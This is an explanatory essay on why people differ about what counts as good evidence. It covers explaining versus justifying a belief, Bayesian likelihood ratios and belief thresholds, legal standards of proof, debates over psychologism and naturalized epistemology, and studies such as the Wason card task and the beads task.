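# Why people differ on what counts as good evidence: standards of proof and justification

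## What is the difference between explaining a belief and justifying it?

A standard of proof is the amount and kind of evidence a person or institution requires before accepting a claim. Courts state their standards, but most people never do and may not know what theirs are. These standards differ, so evidence that satisfies one person can seem weak to another, or not seem like evidence at all. Psychologists study why each person finds the evidence convincing or unconvincing. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and reasonable belief, ask whether either person is right.

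Suppose two teachers read the same report on a new reading programme. The researchers ran a trial in a few dozen schools, found that pupils on the programme scored higher, and concluded that it works. One teacher is convinced, but the other doesn't think the researchers have shown that it works.

One could ask how each teacher came to respond that way. Perhaps the first has used a similar programme and enjoyed it, while the second once spent a year on a fashionable method that his school then dropped. These facts explain the responses, but they don't show whether the trial supports the conclusion. To find that out, one would have to examine the trial itself: how many schools took part, who chose them, and what happened to the pupils who left halfway. In *On the Fall of Reichenbach’s Contexts*, Aufrecht (2018) quotes Sturm and Gigerenzer, who distinguish two questions about any claim p: "How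 did someone come to accept that p?" and "Is p justified?"

People confuse explaining a belief with justifying it partly because we use "why" to ask for both. If someone asks the first teacher why she believes in the programme, she will give reasons, such as the rise in scores, even if she believes in it mainly because of her own happy experience. If they ask why her colleague doubts it, she may point to his past rather than his reasons.

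### Reichenbach's two contexts

The best-known version of the distinction comes from the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), he argued that people's thoughts, including those of great scientists, jump about, skip steps and seldom follow the course logic prescribes. So no theory could both give the complete logical case for a conclusion and accurately describe how someone reached it. He assigned the description of actual thinking to psychology. Epistemology, in his view, keeps the starting point and the conclusion but replaces the steps between them with steps that can be justified. He called the result a "rational reconstruction", a term he took from Rudolf Carnap.

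His illustration was the gap between the way a mathematician finds a theorem and the way she presents it in print. The finding belongs to the context of discovery, the presentation to the context of justification. In the same way the details of Einstein's life belong to the first context, and the arguments and evidence for relativity to the second. Reichenbach drew one consequence bluntly: it is never a fair objection to a reconstruction that nobody actually thinks that way. (Whether findings about actual thinking can bear on how people ought to think by some less direct route is still in dispute.)

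Later philosophers have mostly taken the two contexts to separate describing from evaluating. Paul Hoyningen-Huene defends a "lean" version of this view, in which the contexts are two perspectives on one claim and need not be two stages in time. Most people now want no more than that from the distinction, but Aufrecht makes a good case that it isn't quite what Reichenbach meant. He gave philosophers three tasks: to describe the arguments that scientists present, to criticise those arguments, and to advise on the consequences of the choices scientists face. On her reading, the contexts separate psychology only from the first task. A rational reconstruction can therefore contain a logical mistake, which philosophers still have to identify as part of the second task.

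The case a person makes for a belief, however tidy, does not show why he holds it or that anyone should. Suppose the doubting teacher writes down his objection that the trial was too small. This is the case he would make if someone asked, but what went through his head was mostly irritation, and the trial may have been large enough. Arguments about evidence consist largely of cases people make in this way.

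### Having good reasons and believing because of them

Causes matter to justification in one kind of case. Turri, in *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, describes two jurors, Miss Knowit and Miss Not, who pay close attention through the same trial. Both end up with good reason to believe that the defendant, Mr Mansour, is guilty, and both correctly believe it. But Miss Knowit believes it because of the evidence, while Miss Not believes it because he looks suspicious. Turri concludes that only Miss Knowit knows that he is guilty.

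Epistemologists would say that the jurors share propositional justification but that one of them lacks doxastic justification. Silva and Oliveira, in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, define propositional justification as having sufficient reasons to believe something. A person can have it without holding the belief. For example, someone who knows that Simon said he would be home, and that Simon is reliable, has justification to believe that he is probably home even if the thought never occurs to her. Doxastic justification (from the Greek for "belief") also requires that the person hold the belief and that it connect in the right way to those reasons.

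The connection between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it is hard to define. Most accounts say that the reason must cause the belief, but not every cause is a reason in this sense. *Epistemic Reasons II* describes Jessie, whose brain lesion makes beliefs pop into her head. The lesion explains why she has these beliefs, but it is not her reason for holding them. Even a belief can cause another belief without being the reason for it. In an example of Alvin Plantinga's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* discusses, a man sees Sylvia, gets flustered, drops his tea on his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief that he saw Sylvia helped cause this belief, but it is not his evidence that his leg hurts.

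Turri adds a second pair of jurors to show that a belief can be based on good reasons and still not be well founded. Miss Proper and Miss Improper both know that Mansour had a motive, that he had threatened the victim, that several eyewitnesses place him at the scene and that his fingerprints were all over the weapon. Both infer his guilt from these facts. Miss Improper, however, relies on tea leaves to conclude that the facts make guilt likely. She reasons badly from good evidence, so her belief is no better founded than Miss Not's.

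Philosophers disagree about a case Keith Lehrer imagined, in which a superstitious lawyer finds a sound but complicated argument for his client's innocence. The lawyer sees that the argument is sound, but the murders are so grisly that only his faith in a card reading can make him believe the conclusion. Lehrer thought the lawyer could know that his client was innocent. Alvin Goldman thought that was plainly wrong if the lawyer believes it only because of the cards. I have no intuition strong enough to settle the question.

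In all of these cases, a bad cause reflects badly on the believer but doesn't change how likely the claim is to be true. Learning what moved Miss Not doesn't make Mansour any more or less likely to be guilty. She could come to hold her belief for good reasons just by attending to the testimony she has already heard. Someone who shows that a belief came from a suspicious face, or from hope, has shown something about the person who holds it, but still has to look at the evidence. The plain word "justification" is best kept for what both jurors have, which is good reason to hold their belief, whatever caused them to hold it.

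### Evidence, credence and the likelihood ratio

Evidence is whatever bears on whether a claim is true. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether it is a physical object like a knife in an evidence bag, the experiences of the person looking at the knife, or the propositions she knows. They disagree less about its role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) describes it as the kind of thing that can make a difference to what one is justified in believing. Evidentialists go further, holding that evidence alone determines what a person ought to believe.

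Evidence can lose its force in two ways. Suppose a stranger tells you that his name is Fritz. If a second, credible person says it is Leopold, you have evidence against the stranger's claim, which philosophers call a rebutting defeater. If you instead learn that the stranger is a pathological liar, you have no evidence for any other name, but you can no longer treat his word as good evidence that his name is Fritz. This is called an undercutting defeater.

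Numbers make it easier to say how far evidence should move someone. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1, so a person who is 70% sure she switched off the gas has a credence of 0.7. A prior is her credence before the evidence in question arrives. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' theorem connects them, and it is simplest in the form of odds:

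posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The credence is the first number in the odds divided by the sum of the two, so odds of 3 to 1 give a credence of 3/4.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), a defendant's blood matches blood found at a crime scene, and an expert says that 5% of people unconnected with the crime would match by coincidence. Many people conclude that the blood is 95% likely to be his. But the expert's figure gives only the likelihood ratio, 1 divided by 0.05, or 20. If there was a 1 in 100 chance that he was the source before the test, the prior odds were 1 to 99. The match raises them to 20 to 99, a probability of about 0.17.

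A fact with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so it is not evidence either way, however shocking it is. A British jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two infant sons after a paediatrician testified that the chance of two natural deaths in such a family was 1 in 73 million. He had assumed without good grounds that the deaths were independent, and an appeal court eventually overturned the conviction. Either murder or natural causes would result in two deaths, so the deaths themselves do not favour one explanation over the other. The comparison depends on how improbable each explanation was to begin with, and double murder is also very improbable. Someone who says "that isn't evidence at all" can mean precisely that they would expect to see the same thing if the claim were false.

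### How sure is sure enough?

A credence does not settle whether to accept a claim. For that a person also needs a threshold, the credence at which they accept it or act on it. Carl Hempel published a way of deriving one in 1962, and Kenny Easwaran and Kevin Dorst later generalised it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out the steps. Let a true belief be worth r, let a false belief cost w, and let suspending judgement score 0. For someone whose credence in the claim is p, the expected value of believing it is

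p × r − (1 − p) × w

Believing does better than suspending judgement whenever this comes to more than 0. That happens when p × r is greater than (1 − p) × w, which is the same as saying

p > w / (r + w)

The probability threshold for belief depends only on the ratio of w, how bad a false belief is, to r, how good a true one is. If the two are equal, the threshold is 0.5, and a person should believe whatever is more likely than not. If a false belief is ten times as bad as a true one is good, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. The evidence doesn't determine this ratio, which reflects how someone weighs finding truths against avoiding mistakes. William James insisted that these are separate aims.

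Not everyone accepts that belief is credence above a threshold. If you hold one ticket in a thousand-ticket lottery, your credence that it will lose should be 0.999, which is above almost any threshold. But many philosophers say you shouldn't believe that it will lose, only that it very probably will. Dorst says in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy* that he once agreed with them, but changed his mind after noticing how people talk. Someone who hears of a 70% chance of rain will readily say "I think it will rain." Weatherson (2024), in *Rationality*, denies that belief simply is credence above a threshold, and also denies that rational belief is rational credence above a threshold. We can still use a threshold, without settling this dispute, as a rough description of the point at which someone will accept a claim or act on it.

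### Verdicts

The same arithmetic covers decisions such as convicting a defendant. A court cannot suspend judgement; it must convict or acquit. Suppose w is the harm of convicting an innocent person and r is the harm of acquitting a guilty one. Convicting then has the lower expected harm when the probability of guilt exceeds w/(r+w). The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is again 0.91. Here, though, w and r measure harm to people rather than the value of being right. Whether such harm should affect what one believes, as well as what one does, is a separate controversy.

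The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), described a standard of proof as an instruction about the "degree of confidence our society thinks he should have", where "he" is whoever decides the facts. The main standards in English-speaking legal systems are these:

- **Reasonable suspicion**: some definite ground for suspecting a person, enough for a police search but far too little for a conviction.
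- **Preponderance of the evidence**, or the balance of probabilities: more likely than not, so above 0.5; the usual standard in civil cases.
- **Clear and convincing evidence**: an intermediate standard for weightier civil matters, at perhaps 0.75 to 0.8.
- **Proof beyond a reasonable doubt**: the criminal standard, at perhaps 0.9 or 0.95.

The numbers come from scholars. Courts have paraphrased "reasonable doubt" in conflicting ways, and one American court warned that attempts to define it only make it more confusing. But the order of the standards is clear enough, and it explains how a criminal jury could acquit O. J. Simpson of murder in 1995 and a civil court could later find against him over the same killing without the two verdicts contradicting each other.

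The reasons judges give for these standards fit the formula well. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a dispute over overtime pay, Justice Brett Kavanaugh defended preponderance as the normal civil standard because it lets the two sides share the risk of error roughly equally, which corresponds to r = w. He listed exceptions where American courts require clear and convincing evidence, including taking away someone's citizenship and ending a parent's rights over a child. In those cases, a mistake against the individual is much worse than one in their favor.

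Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, compares choosing a standard of proof to a fisherman choosing a net. A fine net lets fewer of the wanted fish escape but catches more of the unwanted ones, and a coarse net does the reverse. Even with the threshold set at 0.9, the number of innocent people a court convicts for each guilty person it frees also depends on who comes to trial and how strong the cases against them are.

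A probability alone cannot define a standard of proof. Charles Nesson described a prison yard in which 99 of 100 prisoners attack and kill a guard while one takes no part, and nobody can tell which one. The probability that any given prisoner is guilty is 0.99, yet most people feel that a court could not convict him on that alone. Some legal theorists call this feeling a prejudice against statistics, but most have tried to justify it. If they are right, a standard of proof must specify the kind of evidence as well as the amount.

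### One report, four readers

In the reading programme example, we can suppose that results like those in the trial had an 80% chance of appearing if the programme works and a 10% chance if it doesn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8. Four people read the report.

| Reader | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Credence | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 to 1 | 8 | 8 to 1 | 0.89 | 0.8 | Believes |
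| Ben | 1 to 8 | 8 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Withholds belief |
| Cara | 1 to 1 | 8 | 8 to 1 | 0.89 | 0.95 | Withholds belief |
| Dev | 1 to 1 | 2 | 2 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.8 | Withholds belief |

Ann had no view before the trial, and its result raises her confidence in the claim to 0.89. This is enough for her to believe it, because she counts a false belief as four times as bad as a true one is good, which puts her threshold for belief at 0.8.

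Ben has seen many reading programmes come and go, and he started at odds of 1 to 8, a credence of about 0.11. The trial multiplied his odds by 8, just as it did Ann's, but left him undecided because he started with much lower odds than she did.

Cara agrees with Ann about everything to do with the programme, including the numbers, and differs only in how bad she thinks a mistake would be. Her threshold of 0.95 means she considers a false belief 19 times as bad as a true one is good.

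Dev distrusts the source. Perhaps the company that sells the programme paid for the trial, and he thinks there is a 3 in 8 chance that the researchers would have published a favourable result whatever happened in the schools. Then the probability of a favourable report is 0.875 if the programme works and 0.4375 if it doesn't, and the ratio of the two drops from 8 to 2. His suspicion is a partial undercutting defeater.

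Ben, Cara and Dev might all say "I'm not convinced", and Ann might reply that they are asking for too much proof, but only Cara has a higher threshold than Ann. Suppose the same researchers run a second, separate trial and report the same result. Ben's odds rise to 8 to 1, and he believes the claim. Cara's rise to 64 to 1, a credence of 0.98, and she believes it too. Dev's credence barely changes from 0.67, because researchers who would publish a favourable result whether or not it was true would do so twice. He needs a trial by somebody else. If he trusted that trial and it had a ratio of 8, his credence would rise to 0.94.

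The table does not show who is right, because each figure in it has both a cause and a degree of support. Ben's low prior may rest on a long record of failed programmes or on a grudge against the head teacher who brought this one in, and the arithmetic would be the same either way. Dev may know something about these researchers or may simply dislike companies. Ann's figures support her belief, but if she actually holds it because she is fond of the programme, she is in Miss Not's position. Philosophers also disagree about whether people with the same evidence can reasonably reach different conclusions. Many Bayesians say they can, if they started from different priors, while evidentialists say that the same evidence justifies the same beliefs. No number of reading trials could show that Cara's threshold of 0.95 is too high, so to criticise it Ann would have to argue about how bad it is to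 be wrong.

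## Can facts about how people reason show how they ought to reason?

Psychologists find out how people reason by giving them problems and recording what they do. Some philosophers have thought that such findings could settle, or at least help settle, how people ought to reason. Others think this is like polling a class to find out whether a sum is right. The dispute began over logic, whose rules people used to call "laws of thought", which could mean either descriptions of how people think or instructions for how they should.

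### Frege and Husserl against psychologism

Psychologism is the view that logic is part of psychology or rests on it. It was the main dispute in German-speaking philosophy between about 1890 and 1914. The argument for it is that logic is about judgements and inferences, which happen in people's minds, and psychologists study what happens in people's minds. Theodor Lipps, who held the view, added that psychologists have to explain knowledge and error in the same way.

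Lipps's clarification points to the main problem. If psychologists explain good and bad inferences in the same way, their explanations don't show which are bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychologism* (2007), the logician Gottlob Frege raised this objection about truth, arguing that psychological laws describe when people take something to be true, not when it is true. Rules based on those laws could only require people to keep thinking as they already do, so nobody could use the rules to check whether those habits were any good.

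Frege thought the laws of logic were descriptive, like those of psychology, but that they described truth rather than thinking. He did not mean that logicians, unlike psychologists, study what ought to be. Anyone can turn a true law, including a law of physics, into an instruction to think in accordance with it.

Edmund Husserl argued in 1900 that psychologism, the view that the laws of logic are psychological laws, falsely implies that these laws are vague, merely probable, and about mental events. He also pointed out that people commit fallacies, which they could not do if the rules of valid inference were laws their thinking had to obey. Gerardus Heymans, one of his targets, replied that people who seem to commit a fallacy have misunderstood the premises and then reasoned correctly from what they took them to mean.

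Many philosophers now think that Frege and Husserl assumed what they needed to prove. Moritz Schlick objected as early as 1910 that if logical laws are both exact and psychological, then some psychological laws are exact. That is a fair reply to Husserl's first point. But one can accept the distinction between being true and being taken to be true without settling what logic is, and anyone who has found a mistake in her own reasoning already relies on that distinction.

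### Quine's proposal and Kim's reply

The American philosopher W. V. Quine brought psychology back by a different route. Quine (1969), in *Epistemology Naturalized*, began with the failure of an old project to give science a secure footing by deriving it from sense experience. Nobody can prove scientific claims from observations, because even a modest generalisation covers more cases than anyone has observed. Nor, Quine argued, can anyone translate scientific claims one by one into claims about experience, because most have observable consequences only in combination with much other theory. Without proof or translation, a rational reconstruction of the kind Carnap attempted is just an invented story about how people might have got from experience to science. "Why not settle for psychology?" Quine asked. He thought it better to find out how people really get from one to the other.

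One objection is that using psychology to justify science is circular, because psychology is itself a science. Quine replied that this circularity is a problem only for someone who still hopes to deduce science from something more certain.

Kim (1988), in *What Is "Naturalized Epistemology"?*, agreed that the old project had failed but denied that Quine's conclusion followed. Philosophers who give up on certainty can still ask which beliefs the evidence makes probable. Kim's main complaint was that Quine had changed the subject. Quine wanted to study "how evidence relates to theory", but he proposed to study how stimulation of the senses causes beliefs. That causal process varies between species, whereas how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis does not depend on who is looking at it. A full causal history of the two jurors, Miss Knowit and Miss Not, would mention the testimony that moved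 one and the suspicious face that moved the other, but not that only the testimony was good evidence of guilt.

Kim holds that to call something evidence for a claim is to say it makes the claim more reasonable to believe. So if we drop the concept of justification, we also lose the concepts of evidence and knowledge. Kim asked why someone who had given up all three should turn to psychology rather than ornithology.

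Kim also argued that psychologists need norms even to describe what people believe. We work out people's beliefs by interpreting what they say and do, which we can do only if we assume that their beliefs mostly fit together and fit their evidence. Daniel Dennett had made a stronger argument, that only a fully rational creature can have beliefs at all. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, had already replied to Dennett that we easily attribute a muddled belief to someone if we can imagine falling into the same muddle ourselves. Kim's argument requires only a minimum of rationality, so people could still be systematically bad at particular kinds of problem.

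Quine later denied that he had meant to abandon norms, as *Quine's Acquiescence in Skepticism* notes. He came to describe normative epistemology as a branch of engineering, "the technology of truth-seeking". On this view, psychologists can help find out which methods lead to true beliefs, and anyone who wants true beliefs has a reason to use those methods.

### Reflective equilibrium

Kim's reply leaves open where the norms come from. Nelson Goodman proposed in the 1950s that they come from our own practice, after we adjust our rules and inferences to fit each other. We change a rule if it licenses an inference we can't accept, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. Goodman thought that once rules and inferences agree, both are justified and no further justification is possible. John Rawls, who used the same method for moral judgements, called this state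 reflective equilibrium.

For example, suppose a man believes that a remedy works if people usually recover after taking it. Then he notices that people with colds usually recover after a week of eating toast. He doesn't believe that toast cures colds, so he changes his rule to require that people recover more often with the remedy than without it.

Goodman admitted that it looks circular to justify inferences by rules and rules by inferences, but he called the circle a virtuous one. If he was right, facts about how people reason bear on how they ought to reason, because his method starts from people's judgements.

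### The card selection task

In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason devised a problem that has been central to this dispute ever since. In the version Stich describes, participants see four cards, each with one half masked. They have to say which masks they must remove to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also has one on the right.

| Card | Visible half | Could the hidden half break the rule? |
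|---|---|---|
| (a) | Left: circle | Yes, if it has no circle |
| (b) | Left: no circle | No |
| (c) | Right: circle | No |
| (d) | Right: no circle | Yes, if it has a circle |

Five of 128 university students gave the textbook answer, (a) and (d). The most common answers were (a) with (c), and (a) alone. People do just as badly when the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. But when Wason's colleagues asked which envelopes to turn over to check the rule "if it is sealed, then it has a 5d stamp on it", 22 out of 24 people got it right, although the rule has the same logical form.

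Some of the students who had chosen only (a) then saw what was under the mask on (d). They agreed that it made the rule false, but still insisted that they had needed to see only (a).

The results with the envelopes suggest that most people do know how to test an "if" statement, and that something about the abstract cards gets in the way. The textbook answer may also be the wrong standard for what the students were trying to do.

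### Cohen's argument

L. Jonathan Cohen (1981), in *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?*, argued that no experiment could justify the first of these conclusions. In Stich's reconstruction the argument has five steps:

1. The evidence for any theory of how people ought to reason consists of intuitions about particular cases, which Cohen called "immediate and untutored inclinations" to judge that something is so.
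2. The right theory is the simplest set of principles that captures most of these intuitions. It can ignore a few stray ones, as physicists tolerate small departures from the ideal gas laws.
3. Psychologists who want to describe people's underlying ability to reason, their competence, have to account for the same intuitions, idealised in the same way.
4. So the two theories must have the same content. If people had a different competence, they would have different intuitions, and the norms would be different too.
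5. It follows that ordinary people's competence can't be irrational. When they give wrong answers, the fault lies in their performance, meaning the use they make of their competence on a particular occasion.

Cohen took the distinction between competence and performance from Noam Chomsky's linguistics. English speakers often produce ungrammatical sentences when they are tired or forget what they were saying, and nobody infers that they don't know English. Cohen would similarly not infer that the 123 students who failed the card task lack the ability to reason correctly. Heymans had said something similar about fallacies, and the results with the envelopes seem to support this view.

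The argument is valid, more or less, so everything depends on the first two steps.

### The gambler's fallacy in equilibrium

Stich and Nisbett (1980), in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, had attacked this method a year earlier, with Goodman as their target. They pointed out that some people reason badly and, when asked, endorse the bad rule. Many gamblers think that the longer a number has failed to come up, the likelier it is to come up next. Henry Coppée even taught this in his *Elements of Logic* (1874), where he wrote of a missing face of a die that with each throw "the certainty of its coming draws nearer and nearer". His rule matched the inferences he accepted, so on Goodman's account both were justified. (Coppée was a professor of philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania, a post that Goodman later held.)

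A defender of Goodman could say that Coppée hadn't reflected enough. If someone had asked him how earlier throws could affect a die, he might have given up the rule. Stich and Nisbett say that this question often works, but they also found they could push people the other way. They told a few participants that a fair coin must come up heads about half the time in the long run, so extra tails have to follow a run of heads. Some began to doubt their correct view, and the experimenters stopped, for what they call obvious moral reasons.

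A run of heads does not make tails more likely on the next toss, even though the proportion of heads tends towards a half over many tosses. If a coin lands heads ten times in a row and the next 1,000 tosses split evenly, the total is 510 heads in 1,010 tosses, or 50.5%. The proportion has moved close to a half without tails outnumbering heads in the later tosses. A student might find this argument and the argument that tails is due equally persuasive, but only this one is correct, and it would still be correct if every student preferred the other.

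The defender could therefore insist on more reflection, enough to expose every mistake of this kind. This may well rescue reflective equilibrium as an ideal, but it doesn't help Cohen, whose argument depends on norms that come from the untutored intuitions people already have. If the norms come instead from the intuitions people would have after perfect reflection, an experiment can show that people's present competence falls short of those norms.

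Stich later added a second objection to Cohen. People might differ in their competence at reasoning, just as French and Korean speakers differ in their linguistic competence. If so, Cohen would have to say whose competence sets the norm. He could say that everyone's is right for them, but then a stupid inference would be correct for anyone who finds it natural. Or he could go with the majority, but the majority get some things wrong. For example, when asked about parents who are both taller than about 95% of their sex, most people say that the children will, on average, be about as exceptional in height. In fact the children will tend to be closer to the average.

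Stich and Nisbett considered letting experts set the norm but rejected this because someone who says "the experts accept this rule, but they are wrong" may be foolish but isn't contradicting himself. They concluded that calling a rule justified means saying it fits the considered practice of whichever people the speaker thinks appropriate. When speakers disagree about who those people are, the dispute is more like a political one, and power, personal style and historical accident may decide it.

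This last step seems too quick. Someone who trusts statisticians over gamblers about dice can justify that trust by pointing out that statisticians predict dice rolls better.

### Do abler reasoners agree with the textbook?

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West asked which people give the textbook answer, rather than how many do. In *Individual Differences in Reasoning* (2000), they compared students' answers on many of the standard problems with their scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test. Students who got one problem wrong were more likely to get others wrong. Random slips would not cluster in this way, so they could explain only a small part of the errors. Students with higher SAT scores were also more likely to solve the abstract card task.

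Stanovich and West thought this supported the textbook norm. They relied on Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky's idea that the better people understand a sound principle, the more readily they accept it. The idea can also count against a norm. On some problems about combining a test result with a base rate, like the blood match in the previous section, the students who gave the textbook answer did not have higher scores than the others. Stanovich and West suggested that in such cases the experimenters might be applying the wrong norm, or the students might be reading the question differently.

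The results are hard to explain if every error comes from inattention, but they are weaker evidence about which norms are correct. Able students may have been taught the textbook answer, and the SAT rewards the same skill of attending to a problem's form and ignoring its content. Able people can also accept a mistaken norm, as Coppée, presumably an able man, did in his textbook.

The absence of a correlation is even harder to interpret. In 2008 Stanovich and West reported that many well-known biases have little or nothing to do with cognitive ability. One of them is anchoring, in which an arbitrary number sways someone's estimate of something unrelated. Nobody has concluded from the lack of correlation that people ought to make estimates this way.

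If capable people accept a rule of reasoning after hearing the arguments for and against it, their agreement is some evidence that the rule is sound, though it doesn't make the rule sound. It counts as evidence because such people are better at spotting mistakes.

### Should psychologists stop judging?

Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans think psychologists should give up this kind of argument altogether. In *Subtracting "Ought" from "Is"* (2011), they argued that psychologists should describe how people think without evaluating it, as linguists describe dialects without marking them right or wrong. Their main reason is that more than one norm often applies to the same task. Experiments can help decide between two descriptions of how people think, but not between two accounts of how they should think.

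In the card task, for example, Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that (a) and (c), the supposedly wrong answer, can be the best choice for someone who wants to learn as much as possible about a general rule. Suppose you suspect that a certain mushroom causes a rash. You would look at people who ate the mushroom, and at people with the rash, before checking the millions of people without a rash. The same holds for any rule about two rare things. This analysis fits what people do, but Elqayam and Evans object to counting that fit in favour of the norm, because doing so infers an "ought" from an "is". They make the same objection to Stanovich and West. They also think that marking answers right or wrong has distorted research, for instance by leading psychologists to concentrate on untrained people and unfamiliar puzzles.

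Elqayam and Evans are right that a theory can fit people's behaviour perfectly without showing that the behaviour is reasonable, but it is less clear that psychologists should therefore stop evaluating how people reason. Jonathan Baron, who studies judgement and decision making, replies that the field exists partly to help people decide better, which requires some idea of what "better" means. If Kim is right about how we attribute beliefs, even describing what people believe involves some evaluation. Elqayam and Evans also still allow psychologists to ask how well people's thinking serves their own goals, which is a more modest standard for evaluating it.

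Norms that seem to compete sometimes answer different questions. The question in Wason's experiment was about "these cards", and for four cards the answer is (a) and (d), however rare circles may be elsewhere. For a rule about a large population, Oaksford and Chater may well be right. Finding out which question the students thought they were answering requires experiments.

### Which psychological facts matter

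Facts about what people can do matter, because it makes no sense to demand the impossible. The usual slogan is "ought implies can", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Epistemology* reports that for some philosophers it is the main reason to take psychology seriously. For example, no sensible norm requires people to check that their beliefs are consistent by the most straightforward method, which is to go through every combination of true and false. With 100 separate beliefs there are 2^100 combinations, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years.

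Human limits do not, however, change what the evidence supports. If the card task was too hard for some of the students, we shouldn't blame them for failing it, but card (d) could still have shown the rule to be false.

It also matters how reliable a method is, meaning how often it leads to the truth. Alvin Goldman defined justified belief in terms of the reliability of the process that produces it. One can reject his definition and still think that a method's record is a reason to use it or avoid it. Suppose that a coin toss decides whether there is a circle under each mask. A student who looks only under (a) will declare the rule true half the time, and will be wrong in half of those cases, because (d) hides a circle. A student who looks under both (a) and (d) will never be wrong. Psychologists can discover which method people use, and we can calculate how often it fails. To conclude that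 people ought to use a more reliable method, we need only add that they want the right answer, as most people who ask a question do.

Natural selection does not guarantee that we reason reliably, because it favours whatever helps animals to reproduce, even if that leads them to false beliefs. Quine found some encouragement in Darwin for thinking that our methods are reliable, since creatures that are always wrong in their predictions tend to die young. But Stich describes how a method that is usually wrong could still protect an animal. Rats that fall ill after eating something with a distinctive taste avoid that taste from then on, even if the illness came from radiation that experimenters gave them hours later. If most illnesses in the wild have nothing to do with food, a rat that reasons this way is usually mistaken about what made it ill, but it avoids being poisoned.

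The number of people who find an inference convincing and the strength of their conviction are no better as guides. Husserl observed that if one person finds a claim self-evident and another finds its denial self-evident, one of them must be wrong. In an example from Stich and Nisbett, 581 patients who received a medical treatment recovered and 83 did not, while 287 untreated patients recovered and 41 did not. Many people who see figures like these are sure that the treatment works, even though the recovery rate is 87.5% in both groups.

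## How much do people differ in the evidence they ask for and accept?

Three of the four readers of the report on the reading programme were unconvinced, but only Cara had a higher threshold than Ann. Ben had a lower prior, and Dev distrusted the source. Researchers measuring how much standards of proof vary have to separate these explanations, because people who stop looking for evidence sooner, or ask for different evidence, may do so because they hold different prior beliefs or trust different sources. One way to avoid the problem is to ask a question on which nobody has a prior opinion.

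### How many beads are enough?

In the beads task, a participant learns that one jar holds 60 blue beads and 40 red, and another holds 60 red and 40 blue. The experimenter empties one jar into a box. The participant then takes out beads one at a time and stops when she is ready to say which jar they came from.

Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia (2021), in *Believers in pseudoscience present lower evidential criteria*, gave an online version to 59 psychology students in Barcelona. Every student saw the beads in the same order, so we can calculate how strong the evidence was at each point. A blue bead is 1.5 times as likely if the box holds the mainly blue jar, so each blue bead multiplies the odds on that jar by 1.5 and each red one divides them by 1.5. The table is calculated from even odds, on the assumption that removing beads doesn't change the proportions in the box.

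| Beads drawn | Blue | Red | Credence that the jar is mainly blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 12 | 8 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 14 | 10 | 4 | 0.92 |
| 28 | 18 | 10 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.98 |

The students drew 12 beads on average, but the number varied widely, with a standard deviation of almost 9. One student drew all 50. A student who stopped after three beads would have had more reason to choose the mainly red jar, but the later beads count against that choice.

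The students also rated their agreement with pseudoscientific statements, such as that listening to Mozart makes children more intelligent. Those who agreed more tended to draw fewer beads. The correlation was −0.42, so differences in belief accounted statistically for about 18% of the variation in the number of beads. With so few students, the true correlation could plausibly be from about −0.2 to −0.6.

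In a second experiment, 62 other students steered a cartoon mouse towards cheese in a trap and tried to work out what decided whether it got the cheese. The mouse succeeded only if it took more than four seconds to get there. The students could try up to 100 times but stopped after 32 on average, and only seven found the rule. Those who believed more strongly in pseudoscience again stopped sooner (a correlation of −0.39). Although they had seen less evidence, they also endorsed more of the ten rules that the experimenters suggested afterwards (0.34).

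These are small studies of students, nearly all of them women of about 20, who took part for course credit. Little depended on the right answer, so some may have stopped because they were bored. A student with the same threshold as everyone else could also stop early because she overestimates how strong the evidence from each bead is. If she treats a bead as having a likelihood ratio of 2.25 instead of 1.5, she reaches a credence of 0.9 after nine beads instead of fourteen.

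Some evidence suggests that people with odd beliefs overrate evidence. *Limited not lazy* (Martire, Growns and colleagues, 2020) combined seven studies in which 746 Americans rated strong or weak forensic evidence from 0 to 100. In one study, the strong evidence came from an unbiased expert with a validated technique, and the weak evidence from a partisan with irrelevant qualifications. The researchers classed 125 participants as "endorsers" because they rated the truth of at least one of three claims at 75 or more out of 100: that the earth is flat, that global warming is a hoax, or that vaccines are harmful and someone is covering it up.

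Endorsers rated strong evidence 82 on average and weak evidence 56, so they did not simply accept whatever they read. The others gave 80 and 47. The quality of the evidence changed ratings by about one standard deviation (d = 1.04), and being an endorser made a much smaller difference (d = 0.24). Endorsers seem to have distinguished a little less sharply between strong and weak evidence, but that difference was not statistically significant. Martire and colleagues rightly add that this doesn't show there was no difference.

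Endorsers are defined by having given a false claim a high rating on a slider, and some of them may rate everything highly. But if they do give evidence more credit, especially weak evidence, that could explain why believers in pseudoscience draw fewer beads. They may need to be just as sure as other people but become that sure with less evidence.

### What jurors mean by reasonable doubt

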